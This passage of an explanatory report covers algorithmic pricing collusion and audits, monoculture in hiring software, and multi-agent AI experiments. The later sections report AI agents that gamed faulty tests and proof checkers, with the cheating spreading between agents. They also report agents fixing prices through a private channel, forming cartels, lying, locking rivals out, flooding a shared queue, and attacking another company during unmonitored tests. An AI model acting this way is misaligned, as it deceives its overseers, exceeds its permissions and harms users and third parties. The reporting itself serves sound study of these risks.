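The audit therefore tests for a collective effect one seller at a time, just as an inspector could test for traffic waves with two cars. A seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do. Hotels that all charge more on busy weekdays also pass, because raising prices when demand is high is a sensible response to information they all have.

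The auditor needs data on other prices to estimate what they would have earned, so the algorithm has to vary its prices a little and record the probability of each choice. Hartline and colleagues show that a good algorithm can do this with little loss of performance.

They prefer this to inspecting the code or testing the program in a laboratory. A neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. Laboratory tests can cover only a few of the conditions the program will meet, and a company could design its program to behave well in them, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, is more optimistic about testing, arguing that algorithms follow predictable rules that technical or economic tests can reveal.

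The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. If the seller charging 1.78 pays 1 for each unit but acts as though it pays 1.35, then 1.78 looks like the most profitable price and the seller appears to have no regret. A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. As a partial remedy, Hartline and colleagues suggest that auditors could check prices against the costs that some online platforms ask sellers to enter.

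In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) developed a version of the audit that uses the highest regret consistent with the data. They showed that any more lenient audit would sometimes pass algorithms with lasting calibrated regret. They also showed that comparing a seller's results only with the best single fixed price is not enough, because an algorithm can pass that test and still let an opponent manipulate it into charging too much. However, a seller can still pass the refined audit by pretending to have higher costs.

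### What the law forbids

Tacit collusion alone does not violate US antitrust law. In 1993 the Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful", and courts normally look for evidence of an agreement. One reason is that courts lack a workable remedy. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a company to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries.

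Competitors who use the same software run a greater legal risk, because it can act as a hub that coordinates them. As Ecer and Ekmekci explain in *Between Efficiency and Illegality*, the US Justice Department raised this concern as early as 2010, when it objected to the proposed Google Books settlement partly because the parties would have delegated pricing to a shared algorithm.

The best-known case involves RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors.

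RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. It would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. New York's took effect that December and prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners, even if the data are public. RealPage challenged it in court on free-speech grounds. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies in every industry to pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It bars businesses from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing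 others into following its recommendations.

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it reach two shops whose separate programs watch public prices? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | One company's use of competitors' private data | No |
| New York law | Rent-setting software that combines landlords' data | No |
| California law | Shared algorithms combined with an agreement or coercion | No |
| Regret audit, if a law required it | Prices that leave a seller with high regret | Yes |

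The settlement and the state laws restrict shared data or software, which an inspector can trace. None of them forbids high prices, so they would not apply to the sellers in the simulations by Calvano or Fish and their colleagues. A ban on high prices could cover those sellers, but it might also punish a shop with unusually high costs or turn into price control. Sethi argues that courts can avoid price control by prohibiting particular algorithms and leaving companies free to choose their prices.

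US officials also expect companies to understand the software they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

It is not clear whether a ban on shared software would lower petrol prices in Germany. It might if neighbouring stations use the same supplier, but not if they use different ones. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities first take a census of which stations use which software.

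## Shared hiring software: the same people rejected everywhere

Large employers usually have software score job applicants first, and recruiters mostly look at those it recommends. Many employers buy this software from the same few suppliers. In 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 were customers of one supplier, HireVue (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field that has the same crop.

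Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and therefore reject the same people, the chance is one in five.

| Different models among the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant | Applicants affected per million |
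|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.2¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| Five, each used by two employers | 0.2⁵ | 320 |
| Two, each used by five employers | 0.2² | 40,000 |
| One | 0.2 | 200,000 |

In every row, the average qualified applicant receives two wrongful rejections. An inspector who checked one employer at a time would find a 20% error rate at each and could not tell the rows apart. A qualified applicant rejected by all ten employers has suffered an individual harm, but each employer's records show only one rejection.

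### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

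Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one version of the model, named after the statistician Mallows, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. In this example, the factor is 0.5 if a firm ranks the candidates itself and 0.46 if the algorithm does. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a firm's own ranking.

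| Rankings used | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 6.21 |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its own | 6.38 with the algorithm, 6.14 without |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a type of Braess's paradox. It happens because the best candidate has two chances to be hired when the firms rank candidates independently. Both firms fail to hire her 12.7% of the time when they share a ranking, because it puts her last that often, and 11.6% of the time when they use separate rankings.

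The proof relies on two conditions. One is that the second firm to hire gains from using a fresh ranking, even if that ranking is no more accurate than the first firm's. The other is that the second firm does better when the first uses a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to still be available.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but they can fail in other models. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted lottery, a fresh ranking brings no gain and monoculture has no effect. With 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, two firms can do better by sharing a ranking. The algorithm's advantage must also be small for sharing to hurt the firms. If each wrong pair multiplied the probability of the algorithm's rankings by 0.3 instead of 0.46, two firms that shared it would average 6.64, compared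 with 6.21 separately.

The losses also seem modest. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing an algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, by about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the markets it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can do much better if they account for rivals pursuing the same candidates instead of just following the algorithm. But these totals mainly measure how well employers do, and they can be high even when every firm rejects the same applicants.

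### Measuring sameness

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of how far rejections fall on the same people, which they call outcome homogenization:

*H* = (share of people whom every employer rejects) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ),

where *f*₁ is the first employer's rejection rate, and so on for all *k* employers. The denominator is the share that independent decisions would produce. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants, independence predicts that 16% will fail at both. If 24% do, *H* is 1.5.

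*H* can grow enormously with the number of employers, so comparisons make sense only between groups of similar size. In the ten-employer example, it is 1 when the mistakes are independent and almost two million when all the employers share a model. *H* also doesn't show whether the rejections were mistakes. Every hospital will turn down a surgeon without a licence, which raises *H* even if no hospital uses hiring software.

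Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether sharing training data or a pre-trained model raises *H*. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records of the same kind, even when their error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In one test on photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on the same pre-trained model.

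*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in systems already in use, and improving individual models did little to reduce it. Part of the pattern arises because some cases are harder than others. In dermatology, the cases that human specialists got wrong partly predicted the ones the models got wrong.

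The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a supplier that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, if its decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten, 0.016% would have been rejected from all ten, but 4% were.

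Those predictions are rough, because rejection rates vary widely between positions. The researchers' own baseline accounts for this, and total rejection was still more common than the baseline predicted, however many applications people submitted. They also checked an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as expected if the firms decided independently, which suggests that the single supplier matters.

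When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. Some people were rejected everywhere they applied because they applied to only a few of the available positions. A typical applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. The records contain no separate measure of ability, so they cannot show how many of these rejections were mistakes.

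### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers that buy hiring software from different suppliers may still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

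They also had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models helped a great deal, but much less than independent choices would have. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates.

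A newer study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), suggests that part of the overlap comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The researchers had ten language models choose between pairs of invented applicants, testing each model before and after post-training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

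Much of this increase probably reflects better judgement, because post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten were fairly small open models, and they chose from short profiles instead of full CVs.

How often models make the same mistakes also depends on whether an employer lets them decline to choose a candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake more than 75% of the time when they had to choose, compared with 50% by chance. When models could decline, their mistakes overlapped less than chance would predict.

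### Is it worse to be rejected everywhere?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary rejection is usually not a serious wrong, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if every employer rejects her for the same arbitrary reason, she is shut out of a whole range of opportunities. They consider this objectionable even if the people shut out have nothing else in common. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

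Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless reject the objection. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however the firms choose. Under a shared ranking, a candidate who narrowly misses one job is next in line for another, because the people ranked above her have already been hired. The one-in-five figure assumes that employers never lower their standards, even when posts stay empty. It therefore measures who gets past a screen and is a poor guide to the unemployment rate.

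A shared algorithm can help the applicants it favours. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that it selects weaker candidates but raises applicants' overall welfare, because a candidate who gets an offer from one firm gets one from all of them and can take the job she likes best. Kim and colleagues found the same in simulations. Sharing also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. If firms chose at random, people who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as people who applied to one, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same model.

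This answers the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but not the concern about who is unemployed and for how long. One person being out of work for ten months is probably worse than ten people each being out of work for one, since long unemployment makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would update its ranking when applicants gain new skills. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so people who had played badly could not improve them for almost a year.

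### What the remedies cost

Creel's preferred remedy is for each employer to add some randomness to its decisions, for example by drawing lots among applicants with nearly equal scores. Suppose an employer with 100 interview places gives 80 to the clear leaders and draws the other 20 at random from the 40 applicants closest to the cutoff. If 52% of those just above the cutoff would do the job well, and 50% of those just below, the employer would on average see one fewer good candidate in every 500 interviews. Without lotteries, someone just below the cutoff at ten employers using the same model would be rejected by all ten. With a separate lottery at each employer, the chance of that falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

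These figures are invented, and how much a lottery near the cutoff would really lower the performance of the people hired depends on how well scores in that range predict performance. The lottery also can't help someone the model mistakenly scores far below the cutoff, and widening it to include them would lower performance further. Each employer has to hold its own draw, because if the supplier held one for all its customers, the same people would lose everywhere.

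Requiring employers to use different suppliers could raise or lower accuracy. In the two-firm example, a ban on sharing would raise the average value of a hire from 6.18 to 6.21 if the algorithm were slightly better than the firms' own rankings. If it were much better, the ban would lower the average by 6.5%, from 6.64 to 6.21. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company, although the mistakes of these models overlapped more than those of randomly chosen ones.

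Hedden and Raghavan got the best results in their simulations by averaging many algorithms' scores into a single ranking that every firm uses. Employers make fewer mistakes this way, but they all make the same ones. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could instead post-train models on their own data, which might make their decisions less alike.

Audits across employers do not reduce accuracy, because they only measure what happens. They are difficult because they require tracking the same applicant from one employer to the next, which privacy rules may prevent. Software suppliers often hold the necessary records, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues want public agencies to consider using their investigative powers to obtain them.

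New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, but official guidance appears to let auditors pool several employers' data, which can hide discrimination. Under US guidelines, a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all pymetrics positions combined, Black applicants passed at 90% of the white rate, but when the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell short of the standard for Black applicants. Neither check identifies the people whom every employer rejects, so an auditor would also have to calculate *H*.

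### Mobley v. Workday

A US court may soon decide whether applicants can challenge shared hiring software as a group. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026).

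In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday says those classes could include millions of people.

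Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In effect, Workday denies that there is a monoculture. Records of how the same applicants fared at different employers could test that claim.

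However, a high value of *H* would not prove the plaintiffs' case, because their claims concern discrimination. Software that rejected the same arbitrary set of people everywhere might break none of the laws involved. The court has not yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on whether to break up the age group.

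## AI agents in shared workplaces and markets

AI agents act on their own conclusions, unlike software that scores applicants for a recruiter. They write code, reserve computing time and bargain over prices, increasingly alongside other agents doing the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company put groups of its Claude models into shared workplaces and markets.

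In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

When an agent loses nothing by requesting a shared resource and the other agents keep requesting it, the agent does best by making more requests. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach. In its example, every agent requests extra computing power for its own task until the total passes a threshold, and the server then cuts everyone's allocation. The cut only weakly deters excessive requests because an agent that makes them shares the penalty with all the others.

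### Agents that make the same choice

Agents built on the same model also tend to make similar choices, even when nothing forces them to. When 30 of them started building a computer game at the same time, 18 created branches (separate lines of work on the code) with the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

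Similar choices by AI agents do more harm when the agents compete for space. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied a repeated choice between roads. Adding a warning to the daily message made agents built on the study's main model crowd onto one road, even though they could have gained by switching. People took the less crowded road. A traffic warning is useful only if drivers react to it differently, and copies of one model may all react the same way.

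Sellers can profit from acting alike. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each paid 10 for the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without that channel, they still matched each other's prices exactly by reading a public list. The explicit agreements are much stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices, which are weak evidence on their own because fierce competition would also bring prices together, though close to 10.

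### Groups that fail to pool what they know

Cooperation can also fail when all the agents want the same thing. Suppose four agents have to choose between two flats. All of them know three good points about flat A. Flat B has four good points, but each agent knows only one of them. Every agent therefore sees three points for A and one for B, although B is better.

Anthropic ran 400 decisions of this kind for each model, on subjects such as hiring and investment. Groups of Mythos 5 agents performed best, choosing the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups tended to rely on facts that every member already knew.

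Telling agents to trust each other more would not be a safe fix, because it would help them accept new evidence from a lone colleague but also make them more likely to believe a lone liar. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

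### Three agents with conflicting instructions

The most serious clashes came from ordinary instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and they obstructed and locked out one another. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

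- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one refused to continue.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the dispute.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

In many truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in, which is probably what their users would have wanted. But some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a performance contest. One of them looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. The losers gave up the tasks their users had set, so a truce can still leave two out of three users without what they asked for.

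### Why greater ability was not enough

Newer models generally did better in these tests, so ability seems to help. But the skills an agent uses to get past obstacles also help it shut out rivals. Mythos-class agents often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

Capable agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game over 12 hours. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed about 900 changes or more, but few made it into the finished game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes in. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

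An agent's goal matters as much as its skill. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in one-off games where each player gains by not cooperating, and no model ever cooperated. Better reasoning doesn't change this, because not cooperating is the right choice for a selfish player.

Training can make an agent's behaviour worse. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a Claude model that lied and formed cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out that training and some business training.

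### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents pick up cheating from one another. It reports 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, involving about 20,000 agents. That total counts an agent again in each round of an experiment. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

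Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated.

In teams that shared a record of past work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This high rate came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

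Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that is easy to cheat on produces both more cheats to see and more agents that cheat. The next experiment avoids this bias because Vaid set how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
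|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

Agents probably copy cheats for two reasons. They may take a cheat's acceptance as permission, and the cheat also gives them a method that works when honest code has failed. The evidence supports both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But many agents copied cheats that had never been accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

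Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When an agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of its teammates cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Replacing an agent with a new one also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, but the rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes. Among agents that had seen an empty record, the rate was 32%.

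Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but no verdict on it. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on one of the two problems rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

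Most of that first 11% cannot have come from the planted cheater, because only six of the 191 measured agents, about 3%, were its neighbours. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can start the cheating that neighbours then copy. Which problem the agents were given also matters, since none of the 3,055 agents given the other one cheated.

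The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar chain of events in a Google DeepMind research project. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

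Anderson reports a more harmful case, in which OpenAI agents undergoing security tests attacked another company, Hugging Face. The agents left messages for one another, and at least one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. It is hard to tell how much the messages influenced the agents, because they probably found them only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests.

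### Agents that bargain for people

People outside a group of agents can lose out from the agents' dealings even when no agent cheats. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told an agent what they wanted, and the agents bargained without further instructions. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

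The company secretly ran three more versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so those differences are 12% to 13%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

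The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed the difference. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The participants noticed little even though they could compare the results of all four runs. They may have cared less about a few dollars than about which items they got. They were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and a company selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a user could not easily make up for a weaker model that way.

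*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested a larger market with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses. A customer's benefit was the value of the order minus its price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value. For example, a customer who pays $14 for a suitable meal worth $30 gains $16, but one who pays $14 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $14.

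Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. This does not hurt customers if the offers are equally good, but otherwise they may miss a better offer that arrives later. A restaurant could also gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or cutting its prices. Bansal and colleagues warn of a race to reply fastest, but their experiment could not show one because the simulated businesses could not adapt.

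When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and all three models are now old. Fake awards and invented reviews also led the weaker models to make payments, while the strongest models mostly resisted these tactics. Because the customers were simulated, the study could not test whether people would notice these problems, and a real customer would see only the finished order.

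### Rules, prices and identities

The simplest remedy is a shared rule, like the one that makes two aircraft move in opposite directions to avoid a collision. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on such rules. In one test, a forum helped 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source software by letting them specialise. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the agents with the forum also processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the places both groups searched, they were about equally efficient.

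The agents whose changes to the game clashed also had a forum, so having one does not guarantee cooperation. The sellers used their private channel to fix prices, so in a market it matters who else can read the messages.

Quotas and fees depend less on goodwill. If each request cost a hundredth of a cent, an agent that needed 20,500 requests to get one job accepted would pay about $2.05. Flooding the queue would then lose money if a place in it were worth $1. Anthropic's account of the queue does not include a test of quotas or fees, but Tewolde and colleagues tested a related idea, contracts that require one player to compensate another.

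In one game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Each player therefore gains one point by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A contract could require a player who doesn't cooperate to pay a cooperating partner 1.5 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points instead of 1.5 if the partner cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the partner does not, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

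Contracts and mediators were the two most effective of the four arrangements tested. A mediator is a program that follows published rules and decides for players who delegate to it. It can cooperate when everyone delegates, and protect those who delegate when someone does not. Repeated play also encouraged cooperation when partners stayed the same, but much less when they varied, as they would in a large market.

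Reputation is meant to let an agent check how a stranger has treated others. It requires lasting identities, because otherwise an agent could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Quotas have the same weakness, since someone limited to one request a second per agent can make 1,000 requests a second by creating 1,000 agents.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from Google DeepMind, describes how agents' identities might work. Each agent would have a permanent identifier, and a marketplace could sign a digital certificate that the agent had completed its past deals. A buyer's agent would check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it. Some schemes would also require proof, such as an iris scan, that an agent acts for a unique human, to stop one person from claiming many shares of a resource.

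A certificate is only as reliable as the check it is based on. In Vaid's experiments, an automatic test marked work as "accepted", and this label helped the cheating spread. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also make certificates for programming work more reliable.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which everyone's agent gets the same budget of a special currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power. The aim is for nobody to prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. They acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid better. Project Deal supports that concern, because everyone started with $100 and people with stronger agents still got better prices.

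Their most ambitious proposal is to keep agent markets partly separate from the human economy. Agents would trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread to the human economy. A completely sealed market would be useless because people could get nothing out of it. No single company can decide how separate the markets are, because each gains by letting its own agents trade freely. Forums, contracts, mediators and reputation have been tested in laboratories, but separated markets and equal-budget auctions remain proposals.

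### Would a mix of models behave better?

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to act less alike, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. That should reduce coincidences such as the 18 identical branch names. It would help less with the job queue, where any selfish agent benefits from flooding the system, whichever company built it.

Experiments that mix different AI models give conflicting results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed teams solved logic problems better than teams built on the best single model. But Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that mixing models increased overload when agents competed for a scarce resource. When the resource was plentiful, the same mix helped bring overload close to zero. Mixing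 models is therefore a poor substitute for a quota when resources are scarce, which is when a quota is most needed.

A simpler way to make agents differ is to give each one its own random number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that information every agent received kept their choices aligned, and that private random numbers brought the group's losses close to what independent choices would have produced. Agents could use such numbers to choose between two roads or to decide how long to wait before requesting a slot again.

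Giving copies of one model different personalities affects a group less than mixing different models does. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) found that the attention an agent received in a simulated social network depended more on its underlying model than on its assigned character. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) likewise found that mixing models changed a group's beliefs more than assigning roles did. Laboratory groups made of one model in many roles may therefore be a poor guide to how a mixed population would behave.

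Cheating can also pass between models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on small open models led stronger commercial models to cheat. According to Vaid, they also found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In Vaid's own experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most resistant. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so a model that resists cheating in one setting may not resist it in another.

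Safety scores are little help in choosing a resistant model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four safety tests and found no consistent ranking. Agreement between the tests was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings.

If some models reliably refuse to copy cheating, mixing them with other models could stop it from spreading. Suppose each cheat is visible to six neighbouring agents for one round, and 30% of them copy it. Each cheat then leads to an average of 1.8 more, and cheating spreads. If half of the neighbours run on a model that never copies, each cheat leads to 0.9 more, and cheating dies out. But if a company replaces those agents with a cheaper model that copies half the cheats it sees, each cheat leads to 2.4 more.

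## Building the goals into engineering practice: hazard analysis, Reward Reports and law

Replacing one careful AI model with a cheaper one can disrupt a whole group of agents, so engineers need ways to look for collective effects before they release or change a system. One method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for complex products that rely on software. Older methods mostly focus on which part might fail, while STPA treats accidents as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

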